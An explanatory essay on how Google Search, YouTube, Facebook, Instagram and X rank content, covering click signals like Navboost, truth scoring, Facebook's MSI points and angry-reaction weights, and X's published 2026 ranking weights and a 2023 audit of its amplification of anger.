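For years people who optimise websites for search suspected that Google ranked pages partly by users' behaviour, and Google's staff told them they were wrong. Search Engine Land's *How Google will shift resources to media search* reports that in February 2019 Gary Illyes of Google, answering questions on Reddit, called theories about click-through rate (the share of people shown a result who click on it) and dwell time (how long they stay on the page) "generally made up crap". In the same session he said that RankBrain, a machine-learning part of the ranking system, relied on data, sometimes months old, about what had happened on the results page. That November his colleague Martin Splitt, asked about dwell time and time on page, replied "We're not using such metrics", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Another Google Says We Don't Use User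 Behavior As A Ranking Factor* (2019).

At the antitrust trial in September 2023, Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that the company used clicks in ranking. Search Engine Land's *Former Googler* reports that Lehman had told employees in one of his slides not to discuss the subject, and that he told the court "we try to avoid confirming that we use user data". The reporter in the courtroom thought the reason had to do with discouraging manipulation, but was not sure they had noted it correctly.

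The system at issue is Navboost, which Lehman described as "just a giant table". It records how often people clicked on each page after each query over the most recent 13 months, broken down by location and type of device. A larger log called Glue adds other behaviour, such as how long people hover over a result and how long they stay on the results page. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a summary of testimony by the Google executive in charge of search quality, dates Navboost to about 2005. It was about 14 years old when Illyes and Splitt made their statements.

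Splitt's denial is harder to defend than Illyes's. In the engineer's notes, the basic click signal was "historically" how long a user stayed on a linked page before going back to the results, which is dwell time. Google may have dropped that measure by 2019, or Splitt may have been thinking of data from Google Analytics, the company's tool for website owners, which the questioner had also mentioned. Illyes could say he was denying only particular theories. Even if these explanations are right, the statements left website owners with a false picture. Google had a good reason for secrecy, since publishers who know that clicks affect ranking can buy them, but it could have declined to answer.

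Clicks in Google Search measure more than a page's general popularity because Navboost counts them separately for each query. People who enter the same query are looking for much the same thing, so their choices are better evidence of relevance than a page's total visits would be. Position and clickbait still distort the counts, as they do in a feed, but recording how quickly people return from a page is one way to detect that it disappointed them.

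It is less clear how much user data matters now. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had earlier found it to be a critical input "at every stage of the search process". The court treated Google's store of this data as a fruit of the company's unlawful exclusive agreements, and its December opinion describes the compelled sharing of some of it (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). But Law360's *Judge Told New Google Search Systems Don't Need User Data* reports testimony suggesting that user data will play a smaller role in future. RankEmbed learned from a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and gave better results, though its training data still included search logs.

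### Scoring truth directly

Links, clicks and raters' opinions are indirect evidence of whether a page is accurate. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to measure accuracy directly in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Their software extracted factual claims from web pages as "triples" of subject, property and value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A source's trust score is the probability that a value it gives is correct, so making few claims does not lower a site's score.

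The software scores sources by whether their claims are true, and judges claims by how reliable their sources are. Because each estimate depends on the other, it alternates between them. In the simplest version, every source starts with an accuracy A of 0.8. A source gives the right value with probability A and each wrong value with probability (1 − A)/n, where n is the number of possible wrong values.

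Suppose two pages name a town's mayor as Ahmed, a third names Brown, and there are ten possible wrong names. If each page is right with probability 0.8, it gives any particular wrong name with probability 0.2/10 = 0.02. If Ahmed is the mayor, the chance of these three claims is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128. If Brown is, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.00032, and for each of the nine other names it is 0.000008. Dividing each chance by the sum for all eleven names gives Ahmed a probability of 97 per cent and Brown about 2 per cent.

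The software then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. If the page that named Brown also makes nine claims that are each 97 per cent likely, its accuracy becomes (9 × 0.97 + 0.02)/10, or about 0.88. The software uses the new accuracies to recalculate the probability of each claim, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

The method could count the extraction software's mistakes against a website, and such mistakes are far more common than false statements on the pages. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it, but the programs together report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A second layer of the model estimates whether each page made the claim. Three of the programs produce mostly the same results,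 so the model gives them more weight and treats many of the other two programs' "Kenya" readings as extraction errors.

The team used the method on 2.8 billion triples to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, trust scores and PageRank were almost unrelated. The team also hand-checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. This is good evidence that link popularity and factual accuracy are different things, although the hand check covered only sites that the method already rated highly.

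Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statement that its films are in Hindi. A site could therefore earn a high score by repeating what everyone knows. Coverage was also thin, with over a billion of the more than two billion pages yielding only a single triple. Sites that copy from one another can make an error look well supported. The method did much better when it took its starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of facts, than when every source started at 0.8. But Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so part of the gain may simply be agreement with Freebase.

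The method also handles breaking news badly. If Brown became mayor this morning, the only up-to-date page gets a 2 per cent chance of being right until others repeat the claim. This conflicts with a search engine's aim of favouring original reporting. Many important disputes, such as what caused a recession, don't fit into triples.

Dong and colleagues proposed the score as an addition to signals such as PageRank and listed work still to do. They did not say that Google ranked results with it, and there is no public evidence that it ever did. Google does keep a database of facts, the Knowledge Graph, with five billion entities, but the court describes Google using it to interpret queries and return factual answers, not to score the honesty of websites.

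### The dispute over borrowed reputation

If a search engine ranks pages partly by the reputation of the whole site, the site's owner can charge other companies to publish there. A newspaper might let a voucher company run a section of discount codes, which then ranks higher than the same codes would on the company's own site. Google calls this "site reputation abuse" and has had a policy against it since 2024. Unlike raters, the Google staff who enforce the policy decide what happens to particular pages, and they can demote the offending section through a "manual action".

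Publishers complained that Google's spam policy systematically disadvantaged them in search results and reduced their advertising income, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest platforms and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026) reports that the Commission was concerned Google might be demoting news and other sites for carrying material from commercial partners.

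Google defended the policy as a protection against spam, but then changed how it applies in Europe. Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) reports that since 30 August 2026, manual actions for site reputation abuse have had no effect on results shown to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They still apply elsewhere, so a page that ranks in Berlin can be missing from results in Boston (Rijo, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, 2026). A publisher whose request to reconsider a penalty fails can now go to mediation. According to Rijo's *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* (2026), Google's spam enforcement had never before differed by the user's location.

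For European users, Google is replacing the penalties with a system that can rank the affected sections independently of the rest of the site, so the old rankings will not simply return (Montti, 2026, *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*). A voucher section could then lose the benefit of the newspaper's name without also being penalized. This seems fairer to a publisher whose partner makes something useful, because who supplied a page is weak evidence of its quality. But it depends on software correctly judging where one part of a site ends and another begins.

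mobiFlip's *Google lockert Spam-Maßnahmen in Europa* (2026) doubts that the change is good for searchers, while the Commission has welcomed it and will monitor how Google carries it out. Since the same pages now face different treatment in different countries, researchers could test the doubt by comparing what searchers in each place find and whether it meets their needs.

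## Facebook and YouTube: successive changes of objective

People who open YouTube or Facebook usually don't type in what they want, as they would with a search engine, so the two companies have to infer it. Since 2012 both have repeatedly changed what they optimise their recommendations for, mostly to fix a fault in an earlier objective.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page for everyone. Few people watched the videos it showed, according to YouTube's own history of its recommendations, by Cristos Goodrow. Personalised recommendations replaced the page but still relied heavily on clicks. As VideoNuze explains, a viewer who closed a video immediately still raised its view count, which helped it spread.

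Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds only fans in their bedrooms talking about it. Each click counted in favour of the video it led to. In 2012 YouTube therefore added watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention, the extent to which users keep coming back, rose in the long run.

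An hour of random late-night videos adds as much watch time as an hour of language lessons, even if the viewer regrets watching the random videos. So YouTube began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the minutes spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Arab News reported that the company wanted to keep viewers from feeling bad after hours of uninspired programmes. YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings of viewers who did not answer, and checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

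An invented example shows what each change does. Suppose YouTube shows each of four videos to 100 people:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Watch time | Share of minutes rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Celebrity feud | 12 | 10 | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| Flat-earth film | 6 | 12 | 72 | 90% | 65 |
| Spanish lesson | 10 | 8 | 80 | 75% | 60 |

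The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks, the feud by watch time, and the flat-earth film by valued watch time, because the few people who choose the film love it. The real system combines these signals with many others and makes separate predictions for each viewer. Star ratings also separate good videos from mediocre ones less well than the example suggests. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey therefore offered "not good" and four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

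YouTube's next change, in 2019, was to begin downranking "borderline" videos such as the flat-earth film. These come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and include conspiracy theories and false medical claims. Human evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model trained on their judgements scores the rest. For news, YouTube also promotes videos that score well for "authoritativeness", which depends on factors such as the speaker's expertise and reputation. Goodrow says that a viewer's satisfaction with a flat-earth video is not a reason to recommend it. Watch time and the surveys were attempts to measure better what viewers wanted, but this change overrides what they want. It extended earlier limits on recommendations, which had excluded racy and violent videos since 2011 and downranked tabloid-style ones since 2015.

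YouTube reported that Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By 2021 its recommendations of borderline videos accounted for well under 1 per cent of consumption, and its target was below 0.5 per cent of all views. Downranking therefore reduced the viewing it was aimed at, but these figures don't measure how often the model misjudged a video, or how much people watched the same material through subscriptions and links. YouTube said it left the videos up because there is often no clear consensus about what counts as misinformation.

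It is unclear how much viewing YouTube gave up. Goodrow says that borderline videos are not more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. But a video with a small audience can still hold that audience's attention, which is what a ranking model predicts. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

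The downranking of tabloid-style videos provides better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but recovered within three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. Goodrow puts the eventual gain at 0.5 per cent. A company relying on a two-week test would have abandoned the change before watch time recovered.

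### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would put more weight on interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, though one data scientist later admitted that they had "never really figured out why metrics declined". Rachel Metz of CNN Business dates the plan to December 2017, a month before the announcement.

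Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points:

- a like counted 1;
- an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation counted 5;
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare counted 30.

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a photograph with 100 likes and no comments earned 100 points, while a post with ten likes and ten substantial comments earned 310. The score was the same whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

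The change worked commercially. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The evidence on well-being is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. In a separate test, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

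Facebook's own test didn't find the well-being benefit it had announced, though the change may still have had an effect. Ranking experiments typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a twentieth of the usual spread between people, so even large surveys can miss their effects.

### What publishers and parties learned

Publishers and political parties noticed the change quickly. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One of them, a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of which attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant and every share as plain, the post would have earned 545,000 points before multipliers.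 BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

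These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. Outside measurements are also inconclusive. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but it started counting after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain the increase. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Still, parties in several countries independently told Facebook the same thing, and few parties would volunteer that they had become more negative. Their complaints also fit the incentives the points created.

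Overseas operators exploited engagement too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis which found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement.

Clementson (2026) builds a general argument on this kind of adaptation in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Researchers usually ask whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs, with mixed results. Meta's 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, for example, changed what people saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes. Clementson argues that people who post also learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Ranking could therefore have a large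 effect on public debate even if its effect on each reader is small.

Ordinary platform experiments miss most of this second effect. Suppose 20 per cent of the posts that people see are hostile, and a new formula raises that share by a quarter if the supply of posts stays the same. In an early test, users with the new formula see 25 per cent and the control group sees 20. The company then launches the formula for everyone except a small control group. Publishers adapt by producing more hostile posts, and the share rises to 40 per cent for most users and 32 per cent for the control group. Because both groups read posts by the same publishers, the measured difference between them is only eight percentage points, although the hostile share in the main group has risen by 20.

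Clementson's article is a commentary and reports no new measurements, and nobody knows how large this effect is on a real platform. A researcher could estimate it by comparing publishers that depended heavily on Facebook with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the first group's output changed more after January 2018.

### Anger, reshares and the cuts of 2020

Facebook's staff had doubts about the emoji reactions from the start. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report that also draws on the leaked documents, quotes an employee who warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. People also use the angry face to object to a post, as Zuckerberg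 once suggested to a user, but the formula would then show similar posts more often.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects to the newspaper's emphasis on anger, because Facebook gave all five new reactions the same weight. Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2.1 billion points a week. They did damage because they were concentrated on a small number of bad posts.

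Facebook reduced the weight in stages. The last two columns show the points for two imaginary posts, one with 100 likes and 40 angry reactions and one with 180 likes:

| Period | Weight of an angry reaction | Angry post | Liked post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 300 | 180 |
| 2018 | 4 | 260 | 180 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 160 | 180 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 100 | 180 |

For most of this time, all reactions had the same weight. In 2019, staff had proposed treating anger differently, but managers hesitated to rank one emotion above another. Some employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Later research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, so Facebook could justify its cut to that reaction's weight without judging anger itself.

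After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" material and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active. That is probably right about anger, but Facebook revised other weights in the same period. It raised the weight of "love" to 2 and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to game the system because even a full stop counted 15 times as much as a like.

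Reshares were a harder problem. Internal researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violence "inordinately prevalent" among them, and traced part of this to a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. As a simplified example, suppose your own likely interactions are worth three points for a cousin's photograph and one point for a political rumour. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that you share the rumour, and sharing it would generate 200 points from other people, the rumour gains 0.02 × 200 = 4 points. It then outranks the photograph by 5 points to 3, although you would rather see the photograph.

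In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the downstream component for political and health posts after tests showed that this slowed the spread of false claims. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to encourage healthier conversations, but by then a change with the same aim could be rejected because it lowered MSI.

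Downranking did not always move a bad post down the feed, because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that some reached a billion. Facebook's usual penalty for a bad post was to halve its score, which left a post with a score that high at the top of the feed.

Facebook's researchers had claimed that the ranking change encouraged angrier posts. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, responded to the leaks by saying that the change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not address the researchers' narrower claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to addressing it. He said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce the harm. Dani Lever, another spokesperson,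 said that MSI still aimed to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that the angry reaction's weight was still zero.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook also surveyed users on whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users answered "bad" more often than average, and "good" less often, for posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent.

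The company then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and downranked them. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the test reduced the reach of these posts but also made people open Facebook less often. Facebook then tried and adopted a milder version that left more of these posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits. The newspaper gave no figure for the drop in visits during the first test, so its size is hard to judge.

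Another weakness of the question is that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the wording because the answers matched the company's existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial intervention. The company would then be using users' real answers to support a decision it had already made about which posts it wanted them to condemn.

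### What platform staff know about other signals

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of an off-the-record workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven platforms. They then published the conclusions they could document, often from the leaked Facebook files. Many participants worked on alternatives to engagement and may have been inclined to favor them, but they also reported plenty of failures.

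Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice "far from pervasive". A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model on their answers, together with data about the post, the user and how people engaged with it. For every new post, the model estimates how the user would answer, and the ranking formula treats that estimate the same way as a predicted like. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview by Hendrix (2024), Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, says predicting survey answers sounds ridiculous until one remembers that predicting a click uses the same technology.

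Predicted and real answers typically have a correlation of 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. A weak signal can still improve a feed when the system applies it to thousands of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Participants often got different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

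Negative feedback is easy to collect and works well. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the small X that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts each person would dislike. Scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. But people also report or hide posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to those from users they don't trust.

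Participants also thought that some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Actions that show effort or intention seem to be better predictors, so a long comment counts for more than a short one, and saving a post or following its author is a good sign. Facebook's MSI points followed similar reasoning. But people also put effort into insults, and a formula that counts only effort rewards those too.

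Using measures of quality in ranking, such as a model's estimate that a post is clickbait, can reduce engagement at first but help retention later. In an experiment called the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook stopped using many of these measures to rank posts for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Removing the measures aimed at clickbait and at pages stuffed with advertisements had the biggest effect.

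This is the strongest public evidence that a platform can lose users by optimizing for short-term engagement, and it is consistent with YouTube's experience with tabloid videos. It also explains why companies keep making this mistake. A team that removed the clickbait penalty could pass its launch test, report a success and move on before the damage appeared. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years.

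Improving the quality of what users see may not always keep them on a platform. There is a good case that reducing clickbait does, because clickbait disappoints the person who clicks on it. The case is weaker for reducing posts that please the reader but harm somebody else, because those posts give the reader no reason to leave. Participants said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but the paper found no clear public evidence for this. A platform that wants to reduce harm to third parties may have to accept fewer visits.

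### Your Algorithm

Meta's latest change lets people describe in their own words what they want to see. Instagram began testing a feature called Your Algorithm on its short videos in October 2025, added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users see a list of their likely interests, inferred from their activity, and can correct it. This addresses a weakness in Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests in Reels, which were wrong slightly more than half the time.

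Facebook followed on 13 October 2026 with a chatbot prompt in which people can type what they would like to see, both in the main feed and in Reels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says recommendations respond immediately.

The new controls supplement predicted engagement. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, explains that large language models interpret what people write alongside existing signals such as viewing behaviour. It adds that Meta's announcement gives no formula for weighting the two. Someone who asks for fewer celebrity videos but keeps watching them therefore can't know which signal will count more.

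No public evidence yet shows how many people use Your Algorithm or whether they like their feeds better afterwards. Experience with other controls suggests that few will use it. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users, at most, used any ranking control other than following accounts. The default setting matters far more. When Meta let Instagram users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden.

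These controls may work better than earlier ones for two reasons. A chatbot can handle requests that no menu would include, such as cycling news without arguments about helmets. And Facebook asks its follow-up questions just after people react to a post, when they are more likely to answer. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through prompts and better placement. In 2024, however, some workshop participants doubted that people who ignored simple buttons would write whole sentences to an assistant.

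Meta could test whether its feed controls improve satisfaction and retention by prompting a random group of users to try them and comparing that group with everyone else over several months. Comparing people who chose to use the controls with people who didn't would be misleading, because the first group probably cares more about its feed to begin with. Outsiders can check part of this with automated accounts like those *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used to audit YouTube's recommendations. They could use the accounts to request less of a topic on Facebook, then count how much of it still appeared.

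## X: a published ranking formula

X, formerly Twitter, has published its points for likes and replies, whereas the public learned Facebook's from leaked documents. X first released part of its ranking code in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* lists the main weights: a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply answered by the tweet's author as 75. X then neglected the public code, according to Social Media Today.

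X tried again on 20 January 2026, publishing the code of a new system that Musk promised to update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The January release left out the weights "for security reasons". The 15 May version added a small trained model that outsiders could run. On 13 August, X published the weights and the rules that limit who sees a post.

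### How X builds a feed

In its notes to the May version, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand. The ranking keeps 50 of these, though only 35 are shown, because later safety checks may remove some.

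Phoenix also makes the predictions, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from an open model by Musk's company xAI. The network takes in what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and estimates the probability that the user will take various actions on a candidate post. The May notes list 15 of these, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The network processes each candidate with the user's history but without the other candidates, so a post's predictions don't depend on which posts it competes with.

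X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so engineers no longer decide, for example, that a photograph makes a post more relevant. But people at X still decide how much a reply counts compared with a like. None of the 15 predictions is about whether a post is true or whether the viewer will later be glad to have seen it. X leaves the question of truth mostly to the fact-checking notes that its users write.

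### Probabilities, not counts

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the fullest list of the August weights:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
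| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The software multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who already have. X added this explanation to the code the day after users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. The average predicted report therefore lowers a score by less than half as much as the average predicted like raises it, since 468/1,000 is 0.47. Without a very large weight, such a rare action would hardly affect the ranking.

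Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, made a similar mistake when he told Engadget that the 2023 version added up real likes and replies, and that only the new one uses predictions. According to Milli and colleagues, the 2023 ranking already used predictions of ten types of engagement. The mistake is easy to make when people describe a reply as "worth 27 retweets", because that sounds like a count of actual replies.

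Here is the August formula at work on two posts and one viewer, with invented probabilities and only three of the actions:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 5 = 0.050 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.150 |
| Report | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.023 | 0.0003 × −234 = −0.070 |
| Score | 0.077 | 0.100 |

Post B ranks higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If X cut the weight of a reply to 0.5, A would rank higher, with a score of 0.032 to B's −0.035. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 3.84, so X's weight of 5 puts B first. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software converts negative totals to values in a narrow band just above zero and keeps their order. At a reply weight of 0.5, B would therefore rank below every post with a positive total.

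According to the same blogger, when the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. With this bonus, A would score 0.227, well above B. The bonus does little for posts the viewer is unlikely to reply to, such as a pleasant photograph.

### Adjustments after the sum

X then changes the scores so that no author fills the feed. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, and the next ones keep 62.5, 43.75 and about 34 per cent. These figures fit the formula

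multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

where k is the number of posts by that author already placed higher. However often the author posts, the multiplier never falls below the 0.25 that Antipov reports as the floor.

Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. This is enough to reverse the ranking in the example, even with the reply weight at 5. If A is an original post from a followed account and B is from a stranger, B's score falls from 0.100 to 0.075, just below A's 0.077. Replies and reposts from followed accounts also lose 25 per cent of their score, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

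Another step chooses posts that are less like one another, giving up some predicted engagement for variety. To give small authors a chance, the August settings also let the software raise a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place. Hacker News's second-chance pool is similar, except that people usually choose the stories.

X applies stricter safety rules to strangers' posts than to those of accounts the user follows. One of its spam classifiers is tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also flags many posts that aren't spam. A flagged post can stay visible to the author's followers while disappearing from everyone else's recommendations. A higher removal threshold for followed accounts is sensible because wrongly hiding a post does more harm when the reader has asked to hear from its author.

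### What the ranking amplified in 2023

The weights show that X rewards posts likely to draw replies, but they don't show what those posts are like. The best evidence on that comes from an audit by Milli and colleagues, which compared people's ranked tweets with the latest ones from accounts they followed. They ran the audit on an earlier version of the system, from 11 to 27 February 2023, and published it in a journal in 2025.

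A browser extension covered each participant's screen while it copied their ten ranked tweets. On average, 2.35 of these were also among the ten latest tweets. Participants, all living in the United States, then judged both sets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see such tweets, and rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged the political leaning, whether the author was attacking the other side, and how the tweet changed their view of each side. People could take part once in each of four rounds, and the 806 participants supplied 1,730 usable sets of answers.

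The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations of the answers for the chronological one:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
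| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, because Twitter chose its algorithms partly for their ability to bring people back. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in the readers' place, so they don't depend only on readers misjudging an author's tone.

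The comparison is strong because it takes account of whom each person follows. Earlier studies had found that angry tweets get more engagement, but perhaps people had chosen to follow angry accounts. The audit shows that ranking added anger beyond what people got from the accounts they followed. For political tweets, it also added more anger than people said they wanted.

Some of these differences are several times larger than the typical effects of ranking changes on well-being, but the audit measured the tweets and people's immediate reactions to them. A later seven-week experiment on X examined whether such reactions become lasting attitudes. The audit's participants were also younger than American Twitter users overall and more often Democrats. Ranking also affected the chronological timeline, because it influences whom people follow and what they learn to write.

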